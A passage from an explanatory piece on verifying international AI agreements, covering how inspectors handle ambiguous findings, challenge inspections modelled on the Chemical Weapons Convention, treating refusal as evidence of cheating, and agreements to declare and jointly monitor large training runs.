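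Most searches that find anything will find something ambiguous, such as an unexplained electricity bill or a witness whose story is only partly right. Inspectors can then follow the same steps as with a doubtful witness report, starting by asking for an explanation. Baker and colleagues point out that past arms control agreements benefited from permanent commissions in which experts from both sides could settle misunderstandings early and in private.

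If the explanation is unsatisfactory, inspectors can check a larger random sample at the suspicious site. The IAEA sometimes responds to an ambiguous result by measuring a plant's entire inventory again, which is slow and expensive. An AI inspectorate could recount every chip at a site and rerun more of the site's declared work. The expense gives states a reason to keep their records in order.

An automated test might normally report only whether a model complies. In a disputed case, inspectors could ask to see more, and the two sides could let the test release a few more details or allow a few named people to read the code. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could give away a valuable algorithm. They also suggest that governments could impose partial penalties on ambiguous violations, so that a state can't commit a serious violation through a series of doubtful ones.

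The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state can't refuse, but it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what inspectors see. The treaty's executive council can stop a request it considers abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

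The timetable would need to change for AI. The inspected state may wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting it into the site. That may be too little time to dismantle a chemical plant, but it is ample time to wipe a drive and move sixteen chips across town. An AI agreement would need to require either access within hours or that the state preserve all equipment and records from the moment it receives the inspection request.

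Refusing an inspection is also evidence of cheating. Suppose that 80 per cent of cheating states would refuse a particular inspection, and that 20 per cent of honest states would also refuse it, to protect their secrets. If a state seemed 20 per cent likely to be cheating beforehand, a refusal would raise that to 50 per cent, which justifies further pressure but doesn't prove cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. Governments could then act on the refusal without agreeing on what was inside the building.

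### Promising less than completeness

If inspectors can't confirm that a declaration is complete at an acceptable cost, governments might promise something easier to check. The War on the Rocks article examines an agreement between the United States and China that would set no limit on AI development. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it using records from laboratories and cloud companies. The purpose would be to warn each side about what the other was building.

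An agreement to declare every large run would not remove the completeness problem, because each side would still be promising that its list of large runs was complete. But it would make the problem easier in two ways. The agreement would cover only large runs, which are the easiest to detect. And because both sides could keep developing AI openly, a state would usually gain less by hiding a run than it would under a ban, so a lower chance of detection might deter it.

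The warning would also have to arrive in time. A search that finds half of all hidden sites in a year has only about a 16 per cent chance of finding one during a three-month training run. A state that thought a short lead would give it a lasting advantage might accept that risk. The article acknowledges that such a state, if it were already ahead, would have little reason to join.

Some promises avoid the completeness problem. Baker and colleagues note that when a rule only requires a state to do something, inspectors just need to confirm that the state did it. Two governments could promise to run an agreed safety test on forty named military systems, or to keep a restrained model in service at a particular headquarters. Inspectors could check either promise without searching the rest of the country. Such an agreement could reduce the risk that one of the forty systems causes an accident,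 but it would not stop either government from building systems that the agreement doesn't cover.
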